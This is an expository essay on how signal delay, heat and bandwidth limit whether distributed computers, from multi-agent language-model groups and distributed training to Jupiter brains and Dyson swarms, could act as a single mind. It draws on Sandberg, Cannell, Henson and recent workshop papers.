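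- Synergistic information is available only from several parts together. A staircase light with a switch at each end is an example. The position of one switch tells a visitor nothing about whether the light is on, but the positions of both settle it.

Some researchers would call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome, meaning information that the parts provide only in combination. By this standard, a million identical copies that all do the same thing are not a greater mind, because each one repeats what the others contain. Copies have to differ in role or experience before they can complement one another. Synergy also makes a system more vulnerable, because information that depends on every part is lost when one fails, whereas a system with a lot of redundancy survives the loss of a part.

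In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in a simple game. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number, and their total had to match a hidden target. They couldn't see one another's choices and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten raised their numbers after hearing "too low", the total jumped past the target, and if all ten then lowered them, it fell short again. To win, they had to react differently from one another.

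He ran 200 games with each of three sets of instructions. The groups showed some synergy by his measures under all three. With plain instructions the groups never settled into a stable pattern, and giving each agent a personality made the agents more distinct but no more stable. When he also told the agents to think about what the others might do, they took up lasting, complementary roles and behaved more like a unit. Yet these groups did not win significantly more often than the others. Groups did better when they combined synergy with redundancy, that is, when members played different parts but aimed at the same goal.

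This is probably the best evidence that AI agents can form something more than a crowd, but it is very modest. In earlier trials, each extra member lowered the odds of winning by about 8 per cent, and a single agent allowed to choose the total could have halved the remaining range after each guess. Riedl did not set out to show that the group could beat a single agent. He also warns against treating synergy, which occurs in much simpler systems, as a sign of consciousness.

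Most of the gains so far are therefore what many workers in parallel would produce. Genewein and colleagues come close to saying this when they point out that the specialists in today's groups are often one general model with different instructions, and that efficiency gains often come from parallel work rather than specialisation. The main exception in Kim and colleagues' tests is financial analysis, where connected teams did much better than one agent with a similar budget. Even there, the teams worked like a well-run office, which can be more capable than any of its employees but needs much less integration than a brain.

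### One model, trained in many places

Scattered machines come closest to producing one mind during training, because they can all contribute to the same model. A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time. In a common arrangement, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes a different batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then average these changes, update their copies and move on to the next batch.

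Groups of chips training copies of the same model have to exchange their proposed changes after every step. Otherwise the copies would drift apart, and each group would be proposing changes to a slightly different model. Fast cables make this exchange practical inside one building, but even there it can take long enough to limit the benefit of adding chips. Between distant cities, the chips might spend most of their time waiting for data.

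Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to exchange updates much less often. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same model.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own text for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its copy has moved from the starting point, and the sites average these differences.
4. The average, combined with some of the direction of earlier updates, changes the shared model.
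5. Every site takes the new shared model and begins again.

Suppose one training step takes a second and an exchange between sites takes ten. Ordinary training, which exchanges updates after every step, would need 5,500 seconds for 500 steps, and nearly all of that time would be spent waiting. If the sites exchange updates only once, after the 500th step, they need 510 seconds. In the 2023 experiment, eight workers trained a model as well as the ordinary method did while communicating 500 times less. The method was also robust to workers dropping out or having different kinds of text. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a later paper on how the method scales, recommends keeping each copy of the model within one site, where the links are fast, and using the slow links between sites only to merge the copies occasionally.

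Merging the sites' models is a real form of integration, because the shared model then contains something of what every site has learned. A site trained only on medical text can benefit from another trained only on law. Distance between the sites matters much less than in ordinary training, so the same approach might suit data centres in orbit. However, each exchange still has to carry a change for every parameter, so the sites need a lot of bandwidth even if they use it rarely.

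Training a model at eight sites does not make them a single mind. Once training ends, every site can run its own copy, and the copies answer questions separately. During training, each site updates its own copy for hundreds of steps before the sites merge them, so each copy learns things that the others haven't yet learned. The longer messages take to cross the system, the longer the sites have to train separately to avoid waiting, and the more their copies can differ by the next merger.

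## How signal delay limits the size and speed of a mind

How much a delay matters depends on the speed of the process it holds up. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1999) expressed this as a ratio that applies equally to a brain, a chip and a swarm of computers around a star.

### The delay ratio

The delay ratio, S, is the time a signal needs to cross a system, divided by the time of one basic step of the system's processing. The crossing time is the length of the system divided by the speed of its signals, so:

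S = length / (signal speed × step time)

When S is well below 1, a signal from any part of the mind reaches every other part before the next step begins. When S is 1,000, data from the far side takes 1,000 steps to arrive, or 2,000 if it must first be requested.

For the brain, Sandberg used a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, about the time a neuron needs to fire. A signal crosses in 0.1 / 100 = 0.001 seconds, or one step, so S is 1. These inputs are rough, since many nerve fibres carry signals much more slowly. Computer chips had a lower S in 1999, between 0.001 and 0.01, but they have since lost that advantage. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, points out that a signal can no longer come close to crossing a whole chip in one clock cycle. Even light travels only 6 centimetres in one cycle at 5 gigahertz,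 not much more than a chip's width.

Sandberg's S of about 3 for the internet, only slightly higher than the brain's, is too low. He gave the internet a length of 1,000 kilometres, but places on opposite sides of the Earth are 20,000 kilometres apart over the surface. Even with his length, S is 3 only if a step takes about a millisecond. He also mentioned delays of hundreds of milliseconds between continents, which don't fit an S of 3. The table shows the recalculated S and adds three of his hypothetical machines.

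| System | Time to cross | One step | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 |
| Internet, 1,000 km at light speed | 3.3 ms | 1 ms | about 3 |
| Internet, 20,000 km at light speed | 67 ms | 1 ms | 67 |
| Internet, 20,000 km of optical fibre | 95 ms | 1 ms | 95 |
| Internet, measured delay | 200 ms | 1 ms | 200 |
| Jupiter brain | 0.04 s | 10⁻¹² s | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Dyson swarm | 660 s | 10⁻¹² s | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
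| Ball of quark matter | 0.0003 s | 10⁻²⁴ s | 3 × 10²⁰ |

The fibre figure comes from a later paper, *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), which puts the speed of light in optical fibre at about 70 per cent of its speed in empty space. Measured delays usually cover the round trip. If the 200 milliseconds does, the one-way delay is 100 milliseconds, very close to the estimate for fibre. Either way, the internet is around a hundred times more spread out for its speed than a brain is.

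S still depends on what counts as a step. A millisecond suits neurons, but a person needs at least a tenth of a second to react to anything, so for a network of people the measured delay lasts only 2 steps (S = 2). For a computer that takes a step every nanosecond, the same delay lasts 200 million steps. Replacing the people in a global brain with AI systems therefore means that signals take many more steps to cross the same planet, even though it makes the global brain better suited to space in other ways.

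The last three rows of the table are designs that Sandberg sketched to see what physics would allow. A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical solid computer the size of a planet. Sandberg's version is a ball of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across, whose parts switch in a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. A piece of it with an S of 1 would be 0.3 millimetres wide. The ball of quark matter is by far the smallest of the three, at about 100 kilometres, but it has the largest S because each step takes only as long as a nuclear reaction.

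Even small computers can have the same problem. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd used a similar ratio for an imaginary one-kilogram laptop that runs as fast as the laws of physics permit. The laptop is only 10 centimetres across, but its ratio is about 10 billion. Lloyd found that a computer works entirely in series, one step after another, only when compressed into a black hole.

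### How far a mind could spread at human speed

A neuron can fire in a millisecond, but Sandberg puts the timescale on which a human mind acts as a whole at hundreds of milliseconds. He concludes that a human-like mind running on computers could spread across 30,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second, before delays forced it to slow down.

This is more than twice the diameter of the Earth. A mind with parts on every continent and on some low satellites would fit, but one with parts on the Moon wouldn't, because light takes 1.3 seconds to get there.

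The 30,000-kilometre figure is generous in some ways. It assumes signals travel through empty space, and in fibre the span falls to 21,000 kilometres. It also counts only one-way trips. If one part has to send a signal to another and get a reply within the same tenth of a second, the limit is 15,000 kilometres. The figure also lets the parts get much further out of step than neurons do. A mind that kept the brain's S of 1 with a one-millisecond step could be only 300 kilometres wide. But a tenth of a second is fast for human thought. Catching a ball takes less than a second, while choosing a house can take months, and a mind that made only such slow decisions could be far larger. The figure is best read as a rough limit for a mind that has to react to the world about as quickly as a person does.

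The next table gives the time light takes to cross some longer distances, and the number of tenth-of-a-second moments that pass while a signal travels. The last column gives the same wait for a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person.

| Signal path | Light's travel time | Moments lost | Wait at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.07 seconds | less than 1 | 19 hours |
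| Earth to Mars | 4 to 24 minutes | 2,400 to 14,400 | 8 to 46 years |
| Across a Dyson swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 10,000 | 32 years |
| One parsec | 3.3 years | 1 billion | 3.3 million years |
| Across the galaxy | 100,000 years | 30 trillion | 100 billion years |

The range for Mars comes from *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* in The Space Review. The delay varies with where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. At that distance, according to the article, "a conversation becomes correspondence." For a Dyson swarm, 17 minutes is the longest direct trip for a signal, and the average between two randomly chosen parts would be 11 minutes.

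Some astronomers think the best place for a Dyson Mind would be around a giant black hole at the centre of a galaxy, because matter falling into one can give off far more power than a star. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) considers a swarm one parsec in radius around such a black hole, where a signal would take 3.3 years to get from the centre to the edge. It suggests that latency may matter more than total power in deciding whether the swarm is one coherent mind, meaning a large system whose parts stay coordinated enough to act as one agent, or a loose federation of smaller ones. That seems right, because a swarm that runs short of power can add more collectors, but it can only shorten the delay by moving closer together.

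Stapledon's galactic mind communicates by faster-than-light telepathy. At the speed of light, a signal sent when our species first appeared, about 300,000 years ago, could have crossed the galaxy only three times by now.

### A million times faster

There is no obvious reason for an electronic mind to run at human speed. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second, whereas chips take billions of steps per second. If a mind like ours ran a million times faster, what takes us a tenth of a second would take it a ten-millionth of a second, in which light travels 30 metres. A mind that could span the Earth at human speed would therefore have to fit inside an office building. At a billion times human speed, it could be only 3 centimetres wide.

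Jacob Cannell's *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the same shrinkage from the mind's point of view. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than we do, light seems to move at 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of a jet airliner. Everything in a room seems a million times further away, because the mind does a million times as much thinking as we would while a signal crosses the room.

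Cannell supports his argument with history. For most of the past, news took months to cross a continent, more than a billion times as long as a neuron takes to fire. People came up with new ideas and words faster than they could pass them on to distant groups, so dialects became languages and cultures split. He thinks the telegraph and its successors reversed this. A message now crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, only a few hundred neural steps, and cultures have started to converge. If minds ran a million times faster, a message would again take around 100 million neural steps, which Cannell compares to the Roman Empire or the United States before its Civil War. At a billion times human speed, a message round the world would take more than six subjective years, and he thinks a single world government, or even a modern market, would then be unlikely or impossible.

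The first step may be less drastic than it sounds, judging by Cannell's own numbers. At a million times human speed, a delay of 200 to 300 milliseconds feels like two or three days. Letters took weeks to cross the Roman Empire, which still held together for centuries, and the Pony Express needed about ten days to get from Missouri to California. The fast minds would be better connected than either. But a mind needs much tighter coordination than an empire. Roman governors could act for weeks without orders, while a driver's brain has to coordinate with the body from moment to moment. Cannell makes a fairly good case that very fast minds on one planet would develop separate cultures, and a much stronger one that they couldn't all be parts of one quick-thinking individual.

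Keith Henson, an engineer active in the early space settlement movement, reached a similar conclusion in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He expects people to copy their minds into computers and compete to think faster, partly because cleverness is attractive. Anyone who stayed slow would fall behind, so they would all think as fast as possible. He concludes that surrounding a star with computers is impractical because they would be too far apart to communicate at that speed.

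Some of Henson's arithmetic is wrong in a way that favours his argument. He says that a mind running a million times faster would wait 2,169 subjective years for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit. Light makes that round trip in about 2,000 seconds, which would be 63 subjective years. His waits for the far side of the Earth and for the Moon are also about double what they should be. He objected that two thousand years was a long time for a single state to wait for an answer, but 63 years is less than one human lifetime. A state whose citizens didn't age might manage that delay, though it would still be hopeless for a single mind.

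Henson's estimate for a community is more useful. He allows up to two subjective seconds for a question to go out and the answer to come back. At human speed, people could live up to 300,000 kilometres apart, but at a million times that speed the limit falls to 300 metres. This is ten times the 30 metres above, because people can tolerate a longer delay in a conversation than a mind can between its own parts. Henson pictures a hollow sphere 300 metres across in the deep ocean, where water can carry off the heat. If each mind needs a computer the size of a coffee cup, about 28 million would fit on the sphere in a single layer.

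Each further tenfold increase in speed cuts the sphere's diameter tenfold and its area, and so its population, a hundredfold. At 10 million times human speed, the sphere would hold 280,000 people, and at 100 million times, 2,800.

Signal delay already influences where trading firms locate. Henson quotes the technologist Kevin Slavin on firms that were hollowing out buildings in Lower Manhattan to be close to the point where the internet's cables enter the city. Firms on Wall Street were eight microseconds behind them, the time in which light travels 2.4 kilometres. Sandberg cites estimates that a one-millisecond advantage is worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. This is solid evidence that programs competing over the same fast-changing data will be placed close together, but weaker evidence about minds engaged in other activities.

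### Would a fast mind care about waiting?

Many readers of both essays objected that Cannell and Henson had assumed a fast mind would be as impatient as a human. A mind that thinks a million times faster may also live a million times longer, in which case a 63-year wait is a small part of its life. A mind could also be built not to get bored, or it could slow its own clock until the answer came. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) raises the same possibility of slowing the clock for digital minds on long journeys. One reader of Cannell's essay said that a mind bored with watching a bullet cross the room should sleep for a few milliseconds.

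Cannell replied that the real issue was economics. A starship might take centuries to pay for itself, while a society that invested in better computers could double its population every few years without leaving home. Another reader answered that such fast growth would soon hit physical limits, and that whoever had set out early would then own the most resources. Tim Freeman, commenting on Henson's essay, argued that compact communities don't have to stay at home, because each can send out others like itself. They could fill the universe with computers, but he expected the result to be "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms."

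A fast mind with enough patience could send a probe to another star and wait for it, but patience does much less to support the idea of a single large mind. If a trading program sleeps until prices arrive from Tokyo, the prices will be just as old as if it had stayed awake, and its rivals will have acted while it slept. A mind that slows down until its furthest parts can keep up is no longer fast, so it still has to choose between size and speed.

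A second objection, from another of Henson's readers, is more damaging to Henson and Cannell because, if it is right, the mind doesn't have to wait at all. The reader pointed out that the people who paid for Magellan's voyage did other things during the three years it was away. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster could run a thousand times as many projects and return to each when news of it arrived. The 950 Claude agents that searched DNA databases could, in principle, have been on 950 different planets, with little effect on the search until it was time to collect the results.

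### One exchange or a long chain

Signal delay slows computation most when each step depends on the result of the previous one. A language model, for example, writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. Suppose engineers run half the calculation for each token on Earth and half on Mars, when the planets are ten light-minutes apart. Each token then requires a 20-minute round trip. A paragraph of 100 tokens takes 100 × 20 = 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours, however fast the computers are.

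Now suppose that the whole model runs on Mars, and someone on Earth sends it 100 unrelated questions in one message. All 100 answers arrive after 20 minutes, plus the time the model needs to write them. The distance is the same and so is the delay of a single exchange. The difference lies in how many exchanges have to happen one after another:

total time = calculation time + (exchanges in sequence × round-trip time)

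By the same calculation, the fast mind would lose nearly all of its extra speed if it were spread across the Earth, unless its thoughts rarely had to cross the planet. At a million times human speed, a thought takes a ten-millionth of a second. A round trip between opposite sides of the Earth takes 0.13 seconds even at the speed of light, so a thought that needs one such exchange takes about as long as a human one. A thought that needs ten exchanges in sequence takes 1.3 seconds, which is slower than a person. But if only one thought in a million needs to cross the planet, the average thought takes less than a quarter of a microsecond, and the mind still runs at about 400,000 times human speed.

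How often a mind's distant parts would have to communicate depends on what it is thinking about. Sandberg distinguishes the total amount of work in a task from its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on an earlier one. Adding up a million numbers takes one processor about a million steps. A million processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. If neighbouring processors combine their results first, only the last few rounds require signals to cross the whole system. When predicting the paths of three stars that orbit one another, each position depends on the one just before it, so extra processors barely help and distant ones don't help at all.

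Curtis and colleagues therefore recommend that a Dyson Mind "map locally, reduce rarely", which means doing as much work as possible in each neighbourhood and combining the results only when necessary. DiLoCo's training sites, which exchanged updates once every 500 steps, already work much like this. The brain does something similar when its fast, low-level systems respond before the brain as a whole can.

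Signal delay limits even a task that splits perfectly among processors, according to a result that Fisher published in 1988 and Markov describes. Roughly, a signal can travel a distance proportional to t in t steps, so the processors that can contribute to an answer by then lie within a ball whose volume is proportional to t³. Each can do at most t steps of work, so their combined work is at most proportional to t⁴. A job that takes one processor T steps therefore takes at least about the fourth root of T steps, however many processors share it. Ignoring constant factors, a job of a trillion steps takes at least 1,000, and any computer more than 1,000 steps' travel away is too far off to help.

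This limit rarely restricts problem-solving. It would still allow a trillion steps to be cut to a thousand, and few real tasks can be split well enough to get near that. It matters much more for a mind that has to act, because the world keeps changing while the signals travel. Sandberg compares a slow controller to someone steering a boat who reacts too late, turns too far, and then has to turn back. The usual remedy is to let the parts decide for themselves. Empires gave their governors that power, and a Mars settlement with a failing airlock would need it too, since people on Earth would not hear about the problem for at least four minutes.

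Sandberg thinks the pressure to decentralise grows when thinking gets faster but communication does not, because the distant parts can then do more between messages from the centre. Provinces, he says, could even rebel. This is a better reason than boredom to expect fast minds to drift apart, because it applies equally to minds that are perfectly patient.

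## Power, heat and bandwidth

A fast mind benefits from being small because signals take less time to cross it. But a computer turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat, and the more tightly its processors are packed, the harder that heat is to remove. A large mind also needs room for the links between its parts.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that some of this heat is unavoidable. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whatever the cell held before. The cell could have been in either of two states, and now it can be in only one. The laws of thermodynamics don't allow the disorder of the whole world to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much disorder as the cell has lost, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is:

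energy to erase one bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of empty space, the minimum is a hundredth of that.

*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) puts the energy use of an ordinary computer at millions of times this limit. Living cells come much closer. By the figures the paper cites, a cell uses about 26 times the theoretical minimum energy to add an amino acid to a protein.

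Even at the minimum energy per erased bit, a dense machine can produce a lot of heat. Sandberg imagines a molecular computer with a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, all switching 10¹⁵ times a second. If every switch erased a bit at room temperature, each cubic centimetre would give off 2.8 million watts and vaporise.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. Adding 3 and 5 to get 8 normally loses information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. If the computer keeps the 3 as well as the 8, it can recover the 5. This is called reversible computing, because the machine could run every step backwards. Any ordinary computation has a reversible version that needs only modestly more time and memory.

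Even a reversible computer would use some energy. Correcting an error erases information, because it turns several possible wrong states into one right state. A mind that observes the world keeps taking in new data, and once its memory is full it has to erase something to make room. Repairs need energy too. Scharf and Witkowski add that reversible machines may be slow, though this might not matter to a mind with millions of years.

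Cooling makes errors much rarer. The chance that heat flips a bit from 0 to 1 is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier between the two states. For a barrier about as strong as a chemical bond, this factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at 300 kelvins and 10⁻²¹ at 150. A large reversible computer should therefore be very cold.

### How big a solid mind can be

Sandberg's size limit for a solid computer follows from comparing its volume with its surface. Suppose a sphere of radius r produces P watts of heat in every cubic metre. In space it can lose heat only by radiation, and each square metre of a perfectly radiating surface at temperature T emits σT⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The temperature holds steady when the heat produced equals the heat radiated:

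(4/3)πr³ × P = 4πr² × σT⁴

Dividing both sides by 4πr² gives rP/3 = σT⁴, and so:

r = 3σT⁴ / P

At 1,000 kelvins, σT⁴ is 56,700 watts per square metre. Three times that is about 170,000, so the maximum radius is 170 kilometres divided by P. Sandberg notes that some molecular machinery might begin to fail at 600 kelvins, which would reduce the limit to 22 kilometres divided by P.

| Heat per cubic metre | Example | Largest radius at 1,000 K | Largest radius at 600 K |
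|---|---|---|---|
| 0.019 watts | a planet-sized computer | 9,000 km | 1,200 km |
| 1 watt | | 170 km | 22 km |
| 15,000 watts | human brain | 11 m | 1.5 m |
| 2.8 × 10¹² watts | Sandberg's molecular computer | 60 nanometres | 8 nanometres |

The figure for the brain assumes that it uses 20 watts and has a volume of 1.3 litres. Doubling the radius of a sphere gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface to shed heat, so the power used per cubic metre has to halve.

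The formula's limit is too loose for a solid ball, because the inside has to be hotter than the surface for heat to flow outwards. A computer of another shape could do better than the formula allows, because a sphere has the least surface for its volume. Engineers could also pump coolant through the computer and out to large radiators. Sandberg suggests a ring of radiator sails in orbit around a planet-sized computer. But the pipes and radiators take up room, making it harder to keep the computer's parts close together.

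Keith Henson's undersea sphere of 28 million fast minds would produce more heat than seawater could carry away if its hardware were only as energy-efficient as a brain. Each mind, thinking a million times faster than a brain, would need 20 million watts. Together they would use 5.6 × 10¹⁴ watts, nearly 30 times what the whole world uses now. Every square metre of the sphere would have to shed about 2 billion watts, some 30 times what a square metre of the Sun's surface emits. The plan might work with hardware enormously more efficient than a brain.

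### Zeus

Sandberg's Jupiter brain, Zeus, is designed to produce almost no heat. It is a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the limit of about 9,760 kilometres beyond which the pressure from its own weight would break the bonds between the carbon atoms. Zeus has 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, and its builders would have to extract the carbon from the cores of giant planets or from a star. Fusion reactors supply the power, and a surrounding shield keeps out radiation and carries the radiators.

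Zeus runs at 4 kelvins, barely warmer than the space around it. At that temperature its surface can shed only 10¹⁰ watts of heat, about the output of ten large power stations. But erasing a bit at 4 kelvins takes so little energy that Zeus can still erase up to 2.6 × 10³² bits a second.

Zeus's tiny nodes, which switch every trillionth of a second, have to share these erasures. Sandberg says there are 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, but the volumes he gives imply about 5 × 10²⁸. With the lower number, each node can erase about 5,000 bits a second, or one bit for every 200 million times it switches. If every node erased one bit each time it switched, Zeus would heat up to about 2,000 kelvins and destroy itself. Zeus is therefore possible only if its computing is almost perfectly reversible, which is far beyond any computer built so far.

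Zeus could still follow the outside world, because the restriction applies mainly to its thinking. Its erasure budget is more than 10¹⁷ times the traffic that Lingam and colleagues estimated for the internet in 2022, so it could read and then erase everything people send using almost none of that budget.

Most of Zeus is wiring. Each node has about 100 links, of which on average 99 go to neighbours and one goes to a distant node. But the distant links are thousands of kilometres long, and together they take up 2,200 times as much room as the nodes. Sandberg puts the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick, around an interior full of optical connections, much as the brain's grey matter surrounds its white matter. In a larger Zeus, wiring would take up an even greater share of the volume, because the number of nodes grows with the radius as r³ and the length of the long links as r, so the volume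 of wiring grows as r⁴.

Using the links also takes energy. Sending a bit through a noisy channel takes at least k × T joules, though the machine can recover some of this. If Zeus recovered none of it, its heat budget would allow each link only about 70 bits per second. Sandberg expects the losses to be a few orders of magnitude smaller. A thousandfold reduction would bring each link up to about the speed of an old telephone modem, which is very slow for nodes that take a trillion steps a second. Zeus has a huge memory and can do a great deal of local computation, but it can send little data between its distant parts.

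### Why the ultimate limits rarely matter first

Physics also sets absolute limits on memory and speed. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. A litre of the densest molecular memory Sandberg considers would hold around 5 × 10²⁴ bits, so engineers would reach the limit of storing data in arrangements of atoms long before they reached the bound.

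Bremermann's limit, named after the mathematician Hans Bremermann, caps the speed of computation at about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. A kilogram that erased bits at that rate at room temperature would give off as much heat as a thousand Suns. Even reversible molecular machinery would fail at far lower speeds, because beyond about 10¹⁵ steps a second, each step involves more energy than the bonds that hold the molecules together.

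These limits can rule out impossible machines, but they are little help in working out which machines are possible. Sandberg quotes Landauer as saying that "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins," because Landauer distrusted limits that people derive from a formula over lunch.

### Spreading out

A swarm of separate computers avoids most of the heat problem, because each one has its own radiating surface and share of sunlight. Sandberg's example is Uranos, a Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, made from nearly all the solid material in the solar system.

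| | Zeus | Uranos |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 10²⁵ kg | 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg |
| Working temperature | 4 K | 395 K |
| Power | 10¹⁰ watts | 3 × 10²⁵ watts |
| Bits erased per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Typical delay between distant parts | 0.04 seconds | 660 seconds |

Uranos has 17 times the mass of Zeus but can erase about 30 trillion times as many bits. (Sandberg gives a ratio of 10²², which doesn't match his own figures.) If anything, the 30 trillion figure is too low, because he assumes that the swarm converts 30 per cent of sunlight into useful power, which would be about four times the power in the table. But messages in Uranos take about 16,000 times as long. He suggests combining the two designs, with the swarm doing the work and bodies like Zeus orbiting outside it as archives.

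A swarm could also move further out, where it would be colder and each erasure would take less energy. Sandberg calculates that the number of erasures is greatest at 6 kelvins, for a shell 629 light-hours from the Sun. By his formulas, that shell could erase about 440 times as many bits as Uranos, but it would have roughly 20 million times the area, and a signal would need 52 days to cross it. He considers it impractical. Curtis and colleagues report an argument by the astronomer Jason Wright for hot, compact swarms, which do less computing per watt than cold ones but more per kilogram. The Sun gives off far more power than anyone has the material to collect, so a builder would probably run short of material first.

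Brighter power sources force a swarm outwards as well. If the collectors are to stay at the same temperature, a source 100 times as bright has to be ten times as far away, so 100 times the power costs ten times the delay. The Dyson Minds workshop's examples follow this rule closely:

| Power source | Output, in Suns | Distance of a swarm at about 300 to 400 K | Delay from centre to swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
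| The Sun | 1 | Earth's orbit | 8 minutes |
| The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, as it is now | thousands | 100 times Earth's orbit | 14 hours |
| A black hole of a million solar masses, feeding at its normal maximum rate | 30 billion | 1 parsec | 3.3 years |

The bright black hole might suit a civilisation that wants as much computing as possible and doesn't mind dividing it among many minds. A civilisation that wants a single fast-thinking mind would do better with the quiet black hole or an ordinary star. The quiet black hole would also do less damage to panels and radiators, which intense ultraviolet light and X-rays wear away.

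A swarm could soften the trade-off by collecting power over a wide area and beaming it to a compact core, where the most urgent thinking happens. Both Sandberg and Curtis and colleagues mention this possibility. The core would have enough power, but it would still be hard to cool. At 1,000 kelvins, a core one kilometre in radius can radiate about 700 billion watts, which is less than a trillionth of what Uranos collects. Extra radiators would raise that figure, but the swarm would still have to use most of its power elsewhere.

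### How much a link can carry

The parts of a swarm also have to exchange data. The most that a noisy channel can carry without errors is given by the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, and B is the range of frequencies the channel uses, in hertz. S is the power of the received signal, not the delay ratio, and N is the power of the noise. If B is one gigahertz and the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 1 × log₂(16) = 4 gigabits per second. Doubling the signal's power raises the capacity only to about 5 gigabits per second.

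Distance reduces S, because a beam spreads out as it travels. At ten times the distance, the same receiver catches a hundredth of the power. Take a one-gigahertz link that carries 10 gigabits per second between two nearby satellites:

| Distance | Signal divided by noise | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1,023 | 10 gigabits per second |
| 10 units | 10.2 | 3.5 gigabits per second |
| 100 units | 0.1 | 0.14 gigabits per second |
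| 1,000 units | 0.001 | 0.0015 gigabits per second |

Capacity falls slowly with distance while the signal is much stronger than the noise. Once the signal is weaker than the noise, capacity falls about a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in distance. Engineers can compensate with larger dishes, stronger transmitters or more channels, but all of these take power or material away from computing. Messages between the far parts of a swarm mind therefore have to be short, and they also arrive late.

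### Beaming data or shipping it

For very large amounts of data, a swarm might do better to load the data onto a spacecraft, its version of the van full of hard drives. Curtis and colleagues work out when this pays, for a courier that simply follows an orbit around the black hole. One orbit takes 2π√(R³/GM) seconds, where R is the radius of the orbit, M the mass of the black hole and G the gravitational constant. A link with capacity C can send C bits in each of those seconds, so the courier breaks even when it carries:

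I = 2πC√(R³/GM)

Their example is a black hole of 10 million solar masses with a swarm one parsec out.

1. One parsec is 3.09 × 10¹⁶ metres, so R³ is 2.94 × 10⁴⁹.
2. GM is 1.33 × 10²⁷, so R³/GM is 2.2 × 10²², and its square root is 1.49 × 10¹¹ seconds.
3. Multiplying by 2π gives 9.35 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 30,000 years.
4. At one gigabit per second, the link sends 9.35 × 10²⁰ bits in that time, which is about 0.12 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

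The workshop's own answer is about 1 zettabyte, which requires a link of 8.6 gigabits per second. Either amount would be a small load for a courier. Storing 0.12 zettabytes would fill 12 million 10-terabyte hard drives, but only a fifth of a cubic centimetre of Sandberg's densest molecular memory.

A civilisation with the power of billions of Suns could use many radio channels, but even with a million of them, the break-even load would fit into about 190 litres of molecular memory, roughly the volume of a bathtub. The case for couriers is therefore strong wherever the only aim is to move a lot of data.

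Couriers are much less useful to a mind that has to think with the data they carry. A courier can take up to 30,000 years to deliver its load, while a light signal from the centre arrives in 3.3 years. Couriers could travel faster than an orbit requires. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a courier would cover a parsec in about 330 years, but Sandberg points out that moving data as matter takes more and more energy per bit as the speed rises. Couriers also have to pass other parts of the swarm safely, and at one parsec from this black hole, everything in orbit moves at about 200 kilometres a second. They would suit archives, copies of whole minds and the results of long projects, leaving the links free for anything urgent.

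### Data centres in orbit

A mind confined to the Earth would eventually reach a heat limit too. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that the planet would reach the boiling point of water if people released about 22,000 times as much energy as they use now, from sources such as fusion. Energy use would reach that level in 67 years if it grew by 15 per cent a year, the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, and in more than 300 years if it grew by 3 per cent. The 67-year figure illustrates exponential growth and is not a forecast, because it assumes that all energy use grows as fast as data centres' use has. Smith also works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved into space.

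Companies have begun to test that move. Google's Project Suncatcher put a prototype satellite into orbit on 1 October 2026, carrying four Google AI chips. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the satellite's orbit keeps its solar panels in almost constant sunlight, so it doesn't need heavy batteries. The chips run a version of Google's Gemma model that answers simple questions, but only for 15 minutes at a time, because the satellite can't get rid of heat fast enough to run them for longer.

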